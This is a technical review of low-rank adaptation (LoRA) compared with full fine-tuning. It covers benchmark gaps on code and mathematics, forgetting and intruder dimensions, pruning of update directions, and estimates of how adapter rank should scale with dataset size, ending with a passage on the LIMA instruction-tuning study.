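Limiting the rank of an update does harm only if it rules out useful directions. In 2024 experiments, low-rank adapters learned less than full fine-tuning from billions of tokens of code or mathematics, but in instruction tuning, adapters of rank 256 matched full fine-tuning or came close. The adapters also usually preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The learning rate may account for part of the gap in learning, and removing many of the weaker directions from a finished update often does little damage, so these results don't show that a model needs as many directions as full fine-tuning uses.

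### Accuracy on code and mathematics

Biderman and colleagues compared full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B with adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256. They tested the models trained on code on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, and the models trained on mathematics on GSM8K. They also trained models on the Tülu 2 mixture, which combines conversations, mathematics, science, code and other instruction data.

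| Training | Test | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 20 billion tokens | HumanEval | 16.2% | 19.6% | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematics, 20 billion tokens | GSM8K | 15.8% | 16.3% | 20.2% | 29.3% |
| Code instructions, 4 passes | HumanEval | 35.8% | 41.7% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
| Mathematics instructions, 4 passes | GSM8K | 58.0% | 62.4% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| Tülu 2 mixture, 4 passes | GSM8K | 27.5% | 27.0% | 33.5% | 29.1% |

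In continued pretraining, no adapter caught up with full fine-tuning. On code, the rank-256 adapter needed 20 billion tokens to reach 22.4%, while full fine-tuning reached 21.8% after 4 billion.

The result for mathematics is the stronger evidence because the 9.1-point difference on GSM8K is about 120 problems, while the 3.9-point difference on HumanEval is about six. Llama-2-7B scored 14.5% on GSM8K before training. Full fine-tuning raised that score by 14.8 points, rank 256 by 5.7, and rank 16 by only 1.3.

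On code, the gap between rank 256 and full fine-tuning narrowed from 5.9 points at 4 billion tokens to 3.9 at 20 billion, but on mathematics it widened from 3.1 points to 9.1. The code result could therefore reflect slow learning, whereas the mathematics result looks more like a limit on what the adapter can learn.

Instruction tuning narrowed the gap between low-rank and full fine-tuning. On code, full fine-tuning reached its best score of 49.7% after eight passes through the instructions, and rank 256 matched that score after four. But when the models' answers were sampled more randomly, full fine-tuning did better than rank 256 after four passes, unless each model had at least 64 attempts per problem. On mathematics, rank 64 was already within two points of full fine-tuning.

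On the Tülu 2 mixture, rank made less difference. Full fine-tuning's best GSM8K score, 32.4% after two passes, was close to the best score for rank 256. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations, even rank 16 was within one standard error of full fine-tuning. But MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so a small difference could easily go undetected.

A rank-256 adapter has 16 times as many trainable parameters as a rank-16 adapter, so these comparisons can't show whether the higher ranks did better because of the extra directions or the extra parameters.

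### How much of the original model survives

To measure forgetting, Biderman and colleagues averaged each model's scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. Guessing would give about 33%. After continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 54.5% and the rank-256 model scored 61.7%. After 16 passes through the code instructions, the fully fine-tuned model scored 41.4% and the rank-64 model scored about 51%.

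In mathematics, full fine-tuning and rank 256 scored about the same. After 20 billion tokens, full fine-tuning scored 61.8% and rank 256 scored 61.6%. After 16 passes through the instructions, full fine-tuning scored 55.9% and rank 256 scored 56.7%.

A model that learns less will usually forget less, so the fairer comparison is between models that are about equally good at the new task:

| Data | Model | Amount of training | New task | Earlier abilities |
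|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Rank 256 | 20 billion tokens | 22.4% | 61.7% |
| Code | Full | 4 billion tokens | 21.8% | 59.9% |
| Mathematics | Rank 256 | 16 billion tokens | 20.3% | 62.0% |
| Mathematics | Full | 4 billion tokens | 22.4% | 62.9% |
| Code instructions | Rank 256 | 4 passes | 49.8% | 63.1% |
| Code instructions | Full | 8 passes | 49.7% | 44.6% |
| Mathematics instructions | Rank 256 | 4 passes | 62.5% | 59.9% |
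| Mathematics instructions | Full | 2 passes | 64.1% | 59.9% |

For continued pretraining on code, the difference in forgetting falls from 7.2 points to 1.8. In mathematics, full fine-tuning learned slightly more without forgetting more. LoRA has a large advantage only for code instructions, where rank 256 kept 18.5 points more than full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned model trained for longer, but this explains only part of the gap, because it was already at 51.2% after four passes.

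Biderman and colleagues repeated full fine-tuning on the code instructions, once with weight decay and once with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Unlike LoRA, these two standard ways of restraining training left forgetting about the same. LoRA also kept the answers more varied than full fine-tuning did. In 50 attempts at each HumanEval problem, the original model produced the most distinct solutions, followed by the LoRA model and then the fully fine-tuned model. This is a crude measure of variety because it counts two programs as different even if only their formatting differs.

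Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA can forget less than full fine-tuning even when it learns about as much. They trained RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks with both methods and reached nearly the same accuracy, but full fine-tuning did more damage to the model's ability to predict the kind of text it was pretrained on.

### New dominant directions

Forgetting in LoRA seems to have a different cause, which Shuttleworth and colleagues call intruder dimensions. These are directions of the fine-tuned weight matrix whose cosine similarity to every original direction is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. Full fine-tuning produced almost none among the ten strongest directions of each matrix. In Llama-2-7B, LoRA produced them at ranks up to 256, but an adapter of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics had none.

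A limit on rank can lead to intruder dimensions because it forces the update into fewer, stronger directions. If an update spreads its energy E equally over 16 directions, each has a singular value of √(E/16), or 0.25√E. Over 1,600 directions, each has a singular value of only 0.025√E. A random direction in a 4,096-wide matrix typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/64 to each original direction. If the update adds such a direction strongly enough, that direction becomes one of the dominant directions of W and resembles none of the old ones.

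In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) calculated how strong a new direction has to be to become an intruder, using only the singular values of the pretrained matrix. Dividing this threshold by the largest singular value of the LoRA update gives the factor by which the update would have to grow before an intruder appeared. If the factor is below 1, the matrix should already contain an intruder. To test the formula, they scaled 18 trained adapters up and down. The predicted factor was within a factor of two of the observed one for 82% of the matrices. Using each adapter's median observed factor for all its matrices would have been equally accurate, but that requires measuring the factors first and doesn't show which matrices are most at risk.

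Xie and Alanwar found that full fine-tuning stays far below the threshold in every layer. Among adapters of rank 256, the share of matrices with intruders ranged from 0% in OLMo 2 to 91% in Mistral 7B. Whether intruders appear depends on the strength of the update and the singular values of the original matrix, as well as the adapter rank.

In the Mistral model, doubling the strength of the adapter raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.7 to 9,092. Across 16 adapters, perplexity typically reached 1.5 times its original value when the adapter was about 1.4 times as strong as the median threshold. Xie and Alanwar compared interventions of equal size and found that the damage came mainly from matrices above the threshold. Limiting the strength of the update in each matrix reduced forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model, without making it worse at the new task.

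Shuttleworth and colleagues tested the link to forgetting by weakening the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix. They measured forgetting as the increase in loss on text like the pretraining data. The table shows the percentage changes in Llama-2-7B after they reduced these dimensions to 70% or 30% of their strength:

| Instruction data | Adapter rank | Accuracy at 70% | Forgetting at 70% | Accuracy at 30% | Forgetting at 30% |
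|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Mathematics | 64 | +0.3% | −14.2% | −5.8% | −29.1% |
| Mathematics | 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Code | 16 | −0.1% | −13.2% | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| Code | 64 | +0.3% | −4.3% | −5.0% | −12.7% |
| Code | 256 | −0.9% | −7.0% | −4.3% | −12.8% |

Weakening an original direction of similar strength in RoBERTa increased forgetting, so the benefit is specific to intruder dimensions. The paper describes LoRA's forgetting as "vastly localized" in them, which is a stronger claim than these results support, because the intervention reduced forgetting by between 4% and 47%. However, it changed only one intruder per matrix, so others may account for some of the remaining forgetting. Some intruders also contain useful learning, as the 15% loss of accuracy in the rank-16 mathematics model shows.

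Intruder dimensions can't explain why full fine-tuning caused more forgetting than LoRA on code, since full fine-tuning produces hardly any. It must damage earlier abilities in some other way, perhaps through many small changes to the original directions.

More training data can produce more intruder dimensions. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa with rank 8 on subsets of a sentence-comparison dataset, the number of intruder dimensions rose with the size of the subset, then levelled off. With rank 1, the number stayed about the same, perhaps because an adapter with a single direction per matrix has little room for more. The larger subsets probably also required more training steps, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

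LoRA can also forget more than full fine-tuning. With a high learning rate, the rank-8 adapter produced more intruder dimensions and forgot more than full fine-tuning, with no gain in accuracy. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the model before starting the next, LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, and the lowest ranks forgot them fastest. Each task added its own intruder dimensions.

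### Does an adapter need the measured rank?

Iofinova and Alistarh concluded from tests in their small model of invented facts that the measured rank of a full fine-tuning update is not a helpful guide to choosing an adapter rank. It could help if it showed how many directions a task needs.

In full fine-tuning, the measured rank of the update was much higher for ten identical edits than for one. Yet a rank-32 adapter, the smallest tested, could make either the single edit or the ten identical ones while preserving the other facts. Ten different edits required an adapter rank of at least 64.

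For the ten different changes, raising the adapter rank beyond what the edits required reduced accuracy on the remaining facts. But when the model had to learn to give the same answer for one attribute of every subject, rank 128 and full fine-tuning worked best. Accuracy on the other facts was still only about 70% to 80%.

These numbers don't transfer directly to larger models. Rank 32 is an eighth of this model's width, which would correspond to rank 512 in Llama-2-7B. Still, the experiment shows that full fine-tuning can use many more directions than the edit requires.

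### Removing part of a finished update

Another way to test whether weak directions matter is to delete them after training. If the model still works with only the k strongest directions, a rank-k solution exists. If it fails, a rank-k solution may still exist, because training with the rank limited to k could have produced a different update that works.

Altaf edited the update that turns the pretrained Qwen3-0.6B into the released instruction-following model. The table shows how the edits changed the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K. "Weakest" means the weakest directions that together hold the stated share of the update's energy.

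| Edit | Problems tested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the weakest 1.1% of energy to a fifth of its strength | 1,319 | 0.0 |
| Remove the weakest 1.1% of energy | 300 | +0.5 |
| Halve the strength of the weakest 59% of energy | 1,319 | +0.6 |
| Remove the weakest 59% of energy | 300 | −4.2 |
| Reduce the whole update to about 75% of its strength | 1,319 | +3.4 |

The weakest 1.1% of the energy is spread over 17% of the directions, so at least a sixth of this update's directions do nothing measurable on GSM8K. Removing 59% of the energy lowers the score by about four points and leaves an average of about 127 of 1,024 directions per matrix, still more than a typical adapter has. GSM8K is not a very demanding test of this update, because the pretrained model already solves 59.5% of the problems when its prompt includes worked examples, while the released model solves 64.5% with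 its own chat format. The four-point drop may therefore be much of what the update contributed.

Halving the weaker directions did no harm, but removing them did. Shrinking the whole update worked better than either, so a change in score after an edit may come from the update's smaller size rather than the particular directions weakened. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, both larger kinds of edit appeared to reduce accuracy by three to five points, but the set has only 198 questions, so chance could explain the difference.

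Altaf also replaced the update with one that had the same singular values but random directions. With this random update, the pretrained model's GSM8K score fell from 59.5% to 5.8%. The real update improves the model, even though the two updates have the same rank by every measure.

On simpler tasks, models can lose far more directions without losing much accuracy. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fully fine-tuned three models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on four classification tasks. Keeping only the strongest 5% to 20% of the directions lowered accuracy by less than two points. Keeping the same number of random directions worked less well, and keeping the weakest ones worked worst. In a 3,584-wide matrix of their largest model, though, even 5% is 180 directions.

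Removing the weak directions also made the models rely less on misleading cues. For example, a model can learn to label comments as toxic because they mention a particular group of people. The accuracy gap between examples where such cues help and those where they mislead shrank by 23% to 68%. Sun and Troitskii suggest that these shortcuts are mostly in the weaker directions, but they acknowledge that removing part of the update may simply move the model back towards its original behaviour.

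LoRA did not have this benefit. On the toxic-comment task, adapters with ranks from 16 to 256 relied on the misleading cues about as much as the fully fine-tuned model did. An adapter can use some of its few directions to learn these cues, so limiting the rank during training does not have the same effect as removing weak directions afterwards.

In other cases the weaker directions do seem to matter. *How Does SAM-3 Adapt?* (2026) examines an image-segmentation model trained on medical scans. Low-rank copies of the updates to its attention matrices worked better as their rank increased, but never as well as the fully fine-tuned model. The copies left out changes to the rest of the model, which could account for some of the shortfall. Borodin and colleagues' smallest model also lost accuracy when they removed the weakest 30% of the directions in its update.

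An update can also need many directions without needing precise values. Altaf points to BitDelta, a compression method that keeps only the sign of each entry in the update and one scale factor per matrix, with little loss. Such a matrix of signs usually has a high rank. By contrast, Altaf notes that compressing updates to low rank has hurt performance.

### Rank, learning rate, scaling or layers?

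Biderman and colleagues suggest that the high rank of full fine-tuning may explain part of LoRA's lower accuracy. The learning rate is the most serious alternative explanation, especially for continued pretraining on code. In their instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA's best learning rates were at least ten times those of full fine-tuning, and LoRA scored below 90% of its best at every other rate they tested. Yet they list the same rate, 0.00001, for both methods in continued pretraining on code. If LoRA needed a higher rate there too, some of the accuracy gap comes from LoRA training too slowly, which would fit the way LoRA at rank 256 gradually caught up.

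For continued pretraining on mathematics, LoRA used a learning rate four times that of full fine-tuning, yet the gap was larger. The learning rate is therefore a weaker explanation there, but this doesn't rule it out, because LoRA's best rate could have been even higher.

Apparent differences between methods can easily come from the learning rate. A later paper, *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026), compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants that earlier papers had presented as improvements. Different variants needed different learning rates, and once the researchers had tuned each one, the best scores were within 1% to 2% of each other. The paper compared kinds of LoRA, so it doesn't show that a well-tuned adapter matches full fine-tuning.

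The scaling factor can hide the benefit of a higher rank. LoRA software usually multiplies the product BA by α/r, where the user chooses α. If α stays at 32, the multiplier is 2 at rank 16 but only 0.125 at rank 256. Biderman and colleagues found that α = 512 worked much better than 256 or 32 for a rank-256 adapter, at every learning rate they tried. They think this is why some earlier studies found no benefit from higher ranks. The scaling factor can't explain the gap in their own main results, because they set α to twice the rank, which kept the multiplier at 2.

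Shuttleworth and colleagues saw the effect directly in the updates when they gave RoBERTa adapters of rank 768, the full width of its matrices. With α fixed at 8, the effective rank of the updates stayed below 50. With α set to twice the adapter rank, it was above 100. Training therefore does not necessarily use all the directions that a high adapter rank allows.

The choice of matrices to adapt also matters, since the feedforward matrices accounted for most of LoRA's gain on the code instructions. Researchers who adapt only the attention matrices could therefore mistake the effect of leaving out the feedforward matrices for the effect of a low rank. Biderman and colleagues avoid this problem in their main comparisons by adapting both kinds of matrices in every layer.

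Full fine-tuning could also change the model's input and output embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores, but the adapters did not cover them. Biderman and colleagues note that training these tables alongside LoRA might help, but they did not test it. The gap between the methods therefore doesn't measure the effect of rank alone. Comparing their adapters with one another gives better evidence about rank, because the embeddings stayed frozen at every rank. In continued pretraining, each increase in rank improved the final score on both code and mathematics, but it also increased the number of trained parameters.

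## How much adapter rank does a larger dataset need?

If an adapter had to memorise its training data, the rank it needed would grow in proportion to the size of the dataset. For Llama-2-7B, a common estimate gives one unit of rank for every 5 million tokens. In experiments, however, rank 64 was insufficient for a set of code instructions that should have needed only rank 15 by this estimate, while low-rank adapters trained on raw code were sufficient for longer than it predicts.

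### Where low-rank adapters fall behind

The estimate comes from *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab wrote in September 2025. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on Tülu 3, a broad instruction-tuning mixture, and on part of OpenThoughts3, a collection of worked reasoning examples. Each run made one pass through the data. They varied the adapter rank from 1 to 512 and tried a range of learning rates for every condition. They compared the models by loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the training text, because test scores are noisier.

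High-rank adapters learned at almost the same pace as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters followed the same curve at first and then fell behind, and the higher the rank, the later this happened. Their loss kept falling after they ran out of capacity, but more slowly.

Low-rank and high-rank adapters began learning at the same speed because of how the researchers scaled them. The product BA is a sum of r rank-1 pieces, and on the first training step each piece changes by the same expected amount. With the usual multiplier α/r and α fixed at 32, the scaled update is 32 times the average piece, so its expected size on that step doesn't depend on r. A slow start therefore can't explain why the low ranks fell behind.

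Thinking Machines Lab attributes the separation to capacity, the amount of information the adapter's parameters can store. Some of LoRA's other weaknesses are unrelated to capacity. On a subset of 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA did worse relative to full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, and a higher rank did not help. Performance also depended on which matrices were adapted. A rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feedforward matrices, although both had about 0.25 billion parameters.

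### From tokens to rank

The estimate starts with the amount of information in the dataset. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, an ideal compression program using that model can store the token in −log₂ p bits. Adding up these bits over the first pass through the data gives the compressed size of the dataset. For typical language-model data, the average is about 1 bit per token.

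The other ingredient is how much each parameter can store. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on synthetic facts with a known information content and found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter. Dividing one figure by the other gives half a parameter per token, and the rank follows from the shape of the model:

rank ≈ (tokens × bits per token) / (bits per parameter × parameters per unit of rank)

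Raising the rank by one adds one row and one column of numbers to each matrix's adapter. In each layer of Llama-2-7B, this takes 4 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 32,768 numbers for the four attention matrices and 3 × (4,096 + 11,008) = 45,312 for the three feedforward matrices. Over 32 layers, the total is about 2.5 million parameters. At 2 bits each, they store about 5 million bits, enough for 5 million tokens at one bit per token.

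This estimate is an upper bound on the adapter capacity a dataset requires, because it assumes the adapter has to reproduce the text word for word. Fine-tuning usually aims to teach something that applies to new text, which can take far less capacity. For example, a model that has learned to add doesn't need to store any of the answers from a dataset of ten thousand worked additions. Thinking Machines Lab makes the same point and lists the actual capacity requirements of supervised learning as an open question.

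Thinking Machines Lab gives its customers more cautious advice. Its *LoRA Primer* recommends at least as many adapter parameters as there are tokens in the answers, twice as many as the 2-bit figure implies, but calls this "a very rough approximation".

The bound also doesn't show how quickly an adapter learns. The 2-bit figure describes what a network stores after very long training, so an adapter with enough capacity for a dataset may still not learn all of it in a few passes.

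### How many bits an adapter stores

The 2-bit figure came from training whole models, so it was unclear whether it applied to adapters. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured this directly in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by training adapters on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. One sequence doesn't help to predict another, so any compression below 704 bits must come from memory. A trained model that can encode a sequence in 100 bits has memorised 604 bits of it.

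Most of their measurements used a model of 2.2 million parameters, small enough to train for 256,000 steps:

| What they trained | Trained parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| The full model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on feedforward matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
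| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |

The 2-bit figure is therefore at the low end for adapters, and a rank-16 adapter uses its parameters almost as efficiently as full fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, rank-1 adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and the amount was still rising when training stopped.

Feedforward adapters stored 50% more than attention adapters of the same size. On Qwen2.5-0.5B they stored more than four times as much, but some of that larger gap may come from poor training, because the attention adapters on that model were very sensitive to the learning rate and stored nothing at a higher rate.

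Total storage grows slightly faster than rank, roughly as r^1.13, because the bits per parameter also rise with rank. Going from rank 1 to rank 16 multiplied storage by 23. If the same trend held for larger models and higher ranks, a dataset with 100 times as much to memorise would need about 59 times the rank. But the exponent comes from one very small model and ranks no higher than 16.

Reaching these figures took far more repetition than ordinary fine-tuning, which uses each example only a few times. The rank-16 adapter was trained on 4,096 sequences in batches of 512 for 256,000 steps, so it was trained on each sequence about 32,000 times.

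Tan and colleagues also looked at how much an adapter stores in more normal conditions. They trained a rank-4 adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 2,000 three-digit additions. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could hold over 4 million bits, but it stored only about 193 bits specific to those examples, not counting whatever it had learned about addition in general. This is an extreme case because the base model could already do most of the sums, but it shows that an adapter can store far less than the upper bound.

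In another test they hid random eight-digit identifiers, each carrying 26.4 bits, among the training examples. After three passes, the adapter had stored 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared once in the data, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared sixteen times. The 36 identifiers totaled less than 1,000 bits, which the adapter had plenty of room for, so the shortfall came from too little repetition.

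### Testing the estimate on Llama 2

Biderman and colleagues' experiments make a good test, because their adapters covered every attention and feedforward matrix and the size of each dataset is known:

| Training data | Tokens | Estimated rank | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code instructions | 73 million | 15 | Ranks 16 and 64 fell well short, rank 256 matched full fine-tuning |
| Mathematics instructions | 103 million | 21 | Rank 16 fell short, rank 64 came within two points |
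| Raw code | 20 billion | 4,000 | No adapter up to rank 256 matched full fine-tuning |

The estimate for the Magicoder code instructions is about 36 million parameters. A rank-16 adapter has 40 million, but after four passes through the data it was about 14 points short of full fine-tuning's best score. A rank-64 adapter was still 8 points short, even though it has over four times the estimated number of parameters and more than twice the number required by the cautious rule in the *LoRA Primer*. Using the higher storage figure for rank-16 adapters lowers the estimate to rank 9, which fits these results even less well.

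This probably didn't happen because the adapters ran out of capacity. Biderman and colleagues found that the scores were already in order of rank after the first pass through the code instructions. In the Thinking Machines experiments, by contrast, adapters of different ranks performed similarly at first and diverged later, as expected if the smaller ones were running out of capacity.

Differences in learning speed fit the timing better. Biderman's team kept the multiplier α/r at 2 for every rank, so the r pieces of BA were summed rather than averaged. By the argument above, this makes the expected first step proportional to the rank. At equal learning rates, a rank-256 adapter would start learning 16 times as fast as a rank-16 one. The team tuned the learning rate for each method, but unless they also compensated for rank, the smaller adapters trained at a disadvantage. Large batches, each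 with several hundred question-and-answer pairs, could also have hurt LoRA, but they would have held back all three adapters and so can't explain the differences among them.

Another possibility is that the task needs many directions but little information. For example, a full-rank circulant matrix takes few numbers to specify, but no rank-16 adapter can reproduce it, however many bits the adapter can store. The capacity estimate is based only on parameter count, so it could be right about storage and still give too low a rank.

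How researchers measure success also matters. Thinking Machines compared losses, while the Llama 2 tests counted working programs. Baseten, a company that runs AI models for customers, reports in *Practical LoRA Research* (2025) that even small differences in loss can accompany clear differences in task performance. A rank-16 adapter could therefore look nearly as good as full fine-tuning when judged by loss, but much worse when judged by task performance.

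The mathematics instructions contain 40% more tokens than the code instructions, but a lower rank was enough, which is a problem for any rule based on tokens alone. Biderman and colleagues attribute this to the smaller shift from the pretraining data. The dataset is also repetitive, because its makers used GPT-3.5 to rewrite problems from two existing training sets in many variations. Both the smaller shift and the repetition would reduce the new information per token, so the flat rate of 1 bit per token probably overestimates the capacity this dataset needs by more than it does for code.

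For raw code, the estimate fails in the opposite direction. It requires 10 billion parameters for 20 billion tokens, more than the roughly 7 billion in the whole model. At the 3.95 bits per parameter that Tan's team measured for full fine-tuning, about 5 billion would be enough, but these parameters also have to keep what the model learned in pretraining. Full fine-tuning still kept improving up to 20 billion tokens, so a model can benefit from a dataset that it is unlikely to be able to memorise.

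The 2-bit estimate implies that a rank-16 adapter would be full after 80 million tokens of code, a rank-64 adapter after 320 million and a rank-256 adapter after 1.3 billion. The scores showed no clear order by rank until after 1 billion tokens, and in mathematical pretraining they showed no consistent pattern until 4 billion. Noise could have hidden earlier differences, since all the models still solved few problems at that stage. But if the adapters stored only part of the training data, we would expect delays of this size.

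### Gains that level off near rank 64

In most of the more recent tests of SFT, a moderate rank was enough. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from each of two customers' tasks, with ranks from 8 to 128. They measured loss on new examples in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). A loss 0.01 nats higher means the model gives the correct token about 1% less probability.

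| Adapter rank | Loss compared with rank 64, in nats |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.006 to 0.010 higher |
| 16 | 0.003 to 0.006 higher |
| 32 | 0.001 to 0.003 higher |
| 128 | Between 0.0008 lower and 0.0004 higher |

They conclude that increasing the rank stops helping at about 64. A need for more storage again seems unlikely to explain the gains below that point. A rank-8 adapter on Qwen3-8B has over 20 million parameters. If each parameter stores 2 bits, the 5,000 answers would have to average more than 8,000 tokens to fill the adapter.

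The differences are also tiny. In a wider comparison across nine models and four tasks, rank-64 LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement, though full fine-tuning had a lower or equal loss in all 72 pairings. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) compares adapters from rank 32 to rank 256 and likewise reports only marginal gains above a certain rank.

The levelling-off may partly reflect the settings. O'Neill and colleagues kept α at 32 and the learning rate at 0.001 for every rank, so the multiplier α/r fell from 4 at rank 8 to 0.25 at rank 128. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) presents evidence that such settings worsen results most at high ranks. The paper reports training a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 100,000 Tülu 3 examples with many combinations of rank, learning rate and α. A larger α gave a lower loss than any learning rate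 did with a small α, and the gain was greatest at high ranks. With a learning rate suited to full fine-tuning, the best α grew with the square root of the rank and was at least 256 in every setting.

The paper's explanation starts from a single training step. If A changes by ΔA and B by ΔB, the product BA changes by

BΔA + ΔB A + ΔB ΔA

The first two terms follow the gradient and grow in proportion to the learning rate. The last term arises because both matrices in the product change, and there is no reason to expect it to point in a useful direction. It grows with the square of the learning rate. Raising the learning rate therefore makes the last term a larger share of the step, while raising α enlarges all three terms by the same factor.

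O'Neill's team tried α = 64 at rank 64 and found it slightly worse than α = 32. But they kept the learning rate at 0.001, fifty times the rate in the other paper's best runs with large α, so the two results don't conflict. Nobody has yet repeated the rank comparison on these tasks with α and the learning rate tuned together for each rank. Rank 128 might do better with that tuning.

A plateau at one dataset size also can't show how the required rank changes as the dataset grows. In a separate experiment, O'Neill and colleagues increased the number of examples from 5,000 to 15,000, which lowered the loss every time. They also varied the model size, but not the adapter rank.

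### The search for a law

A formula for choosing the rank would need experiments that vary rank and dataset size together. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, come closest. They trained adapters on one or two layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to recite text or telephone numbers, and fitted the reduction in loss with

ΔL = C × r^a × ℓ^(−b) + k

where ℓ is the number of tokens to memorise and C, a, b and k are constants fitted to the data. The formula accounts for at least 98% of the variation in nearly every setting. Holding ΔL fixed and solving for r gives

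r ∝ ℓ^(b/a)

so the rank required for a given quality of recall is a power of the length. If a and b were equal, it would be proportional to the length, as the capacity estimate assumes. Xu and colleagues don't discuss the fitted exponents, so their law gives the form of the relationship but not its steepness. It also covers only verbatim recall, and the fit leaves out cases in which the adapter had already learned the text well.

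The same experiments show that an adapter can fail to memorise data it has the capacity to store. With ordinary SFT, a rank-64 adapter on Llama recalled 59.3% of the telephone numbers, averaged over eight list lengths. When Xu and colleagues concentrated the training on tokens the model still got wrong, an adapter of the same size recalled all the numbers.

Baseten proposes that, for ordinary tasks, the number of examples an adapter can absorb grows in proportion to its rank. The evidence comes from training Qwen3 models to write clinical notes. In evaluations, ranks 1 and 4 began to lag behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while ranks of 8 and above kept up. The loss curves started to level off at about 5,000 examples for rank 1 and about 10,000 for rank 4. Under a proportional rule, rank 4 would level off at about 20,000, so the data fit the rule poorly, but two rough readings are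 too few to establish a different rule.

The bit-counting behind the rule is equally imprecise. The page gives about 1,000 output tokens per example in one place and about 200 tokens that count towards the loss in another. A rank-1 adapter on the 4-billion-parameter model would reach capacity after about 4,000 examples using the first figure and 20,000 using the second. Baseten itself argues that counting tokens is misleading, because clinical notes follow a template and vary much less than, for example, mathematical proofs.

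By contrast, O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2024 scaling law by Biao Zhang and colleagues in which fine-tuning loss falls with model size and the number of examples but barely changes with adapter rank. Practical advice also varies widely. The *LoRA Primer* gives 32 as the default rank, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, recommends 256 for SFT on datasets of typical post-training size. The guide's own test covers only reinforcement learning.

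*Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (Arunan, 2026) gives a theoretical argument that the best rank depends on the task and not on the amount of data. It analyses a simplified problem in which the ideal update has exactly r* directions. An adapter of rank r then has two sources of error: the energy of the directions it has no room for, and noise proportional to rd/n, where d is the width of the matrix and n is the number of examples. The missing directions dominate until r reaches r*, after which extra rank only adds noise. More data reduces the noise but leaves the best rank at r*.

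In tests on two small language models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, the loss on new data rose again at high ranks, clearly in two of three settings. The larger models in the other studies show little sign of this increase. Arunan also proves that a training method that favours low-rank solutions can avoid it.

This conclusion depends on the ideal update having a sharp cutoff in its singular values. If they tail off gradually, the same trade-off makes the best rank grow with the data. An extra direction is worth including when its energy exceeds the noise it adds. That noise is proportional to d/n, so weaker directions become worth including as the number of examples grows. For example, if the kth singular value is 1/k times the first, the kth direction's energy is proportional to 1/k², and the best rank is proportional to √n. A hundred times as much data would then justify ten times the rank,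 whereas the capacity estimate would give a hundred times.

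## What follows for large post-training runs and for small sets such as LIMA?

A fine-tuning set of 1,000 examples would fit in a rank-1 adapter, while a set of a billion tokens could need a rank above 100. These figures estimate the rank needed to store the data. They don't predict the rank of the update that full fine-tuning produces, which can be high even for a small dataset. The difference matters in a long-running dispute over whether alignment, the training that turns a pretrained model into a helpful assistant, mostly adjusts the model's style or changes more than style.

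### LIMA

In 2023, some instruction-tuning sets had millions of examples. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 65B on 1,000. They took 400 answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 pieces of writing from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote another 200 answers themselves, in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant, and adapted the last 50 examples from a collection of language tasks. The set has about 750,000 tokens, nearly half of them in the wikiHow articles.

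One pass through the data took about 31 steps at 32 examples per batch. Training lasted 15 passes, but Zhou and colleagues chose a checkpoint from between the fifth and tenth. They chose it by reading answers to 50 held-out prompts, because perplexity did not track answer quality. The chosen model had therefore trained for roughly 160 to 310 steps.

Human judges then compared LIMA with other models from April 2023 on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. GPT-4's answer was rated better in the other 57% of its comparisons. The judges tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples, but the two training sets differ in the quality of their answers as well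 as in size.

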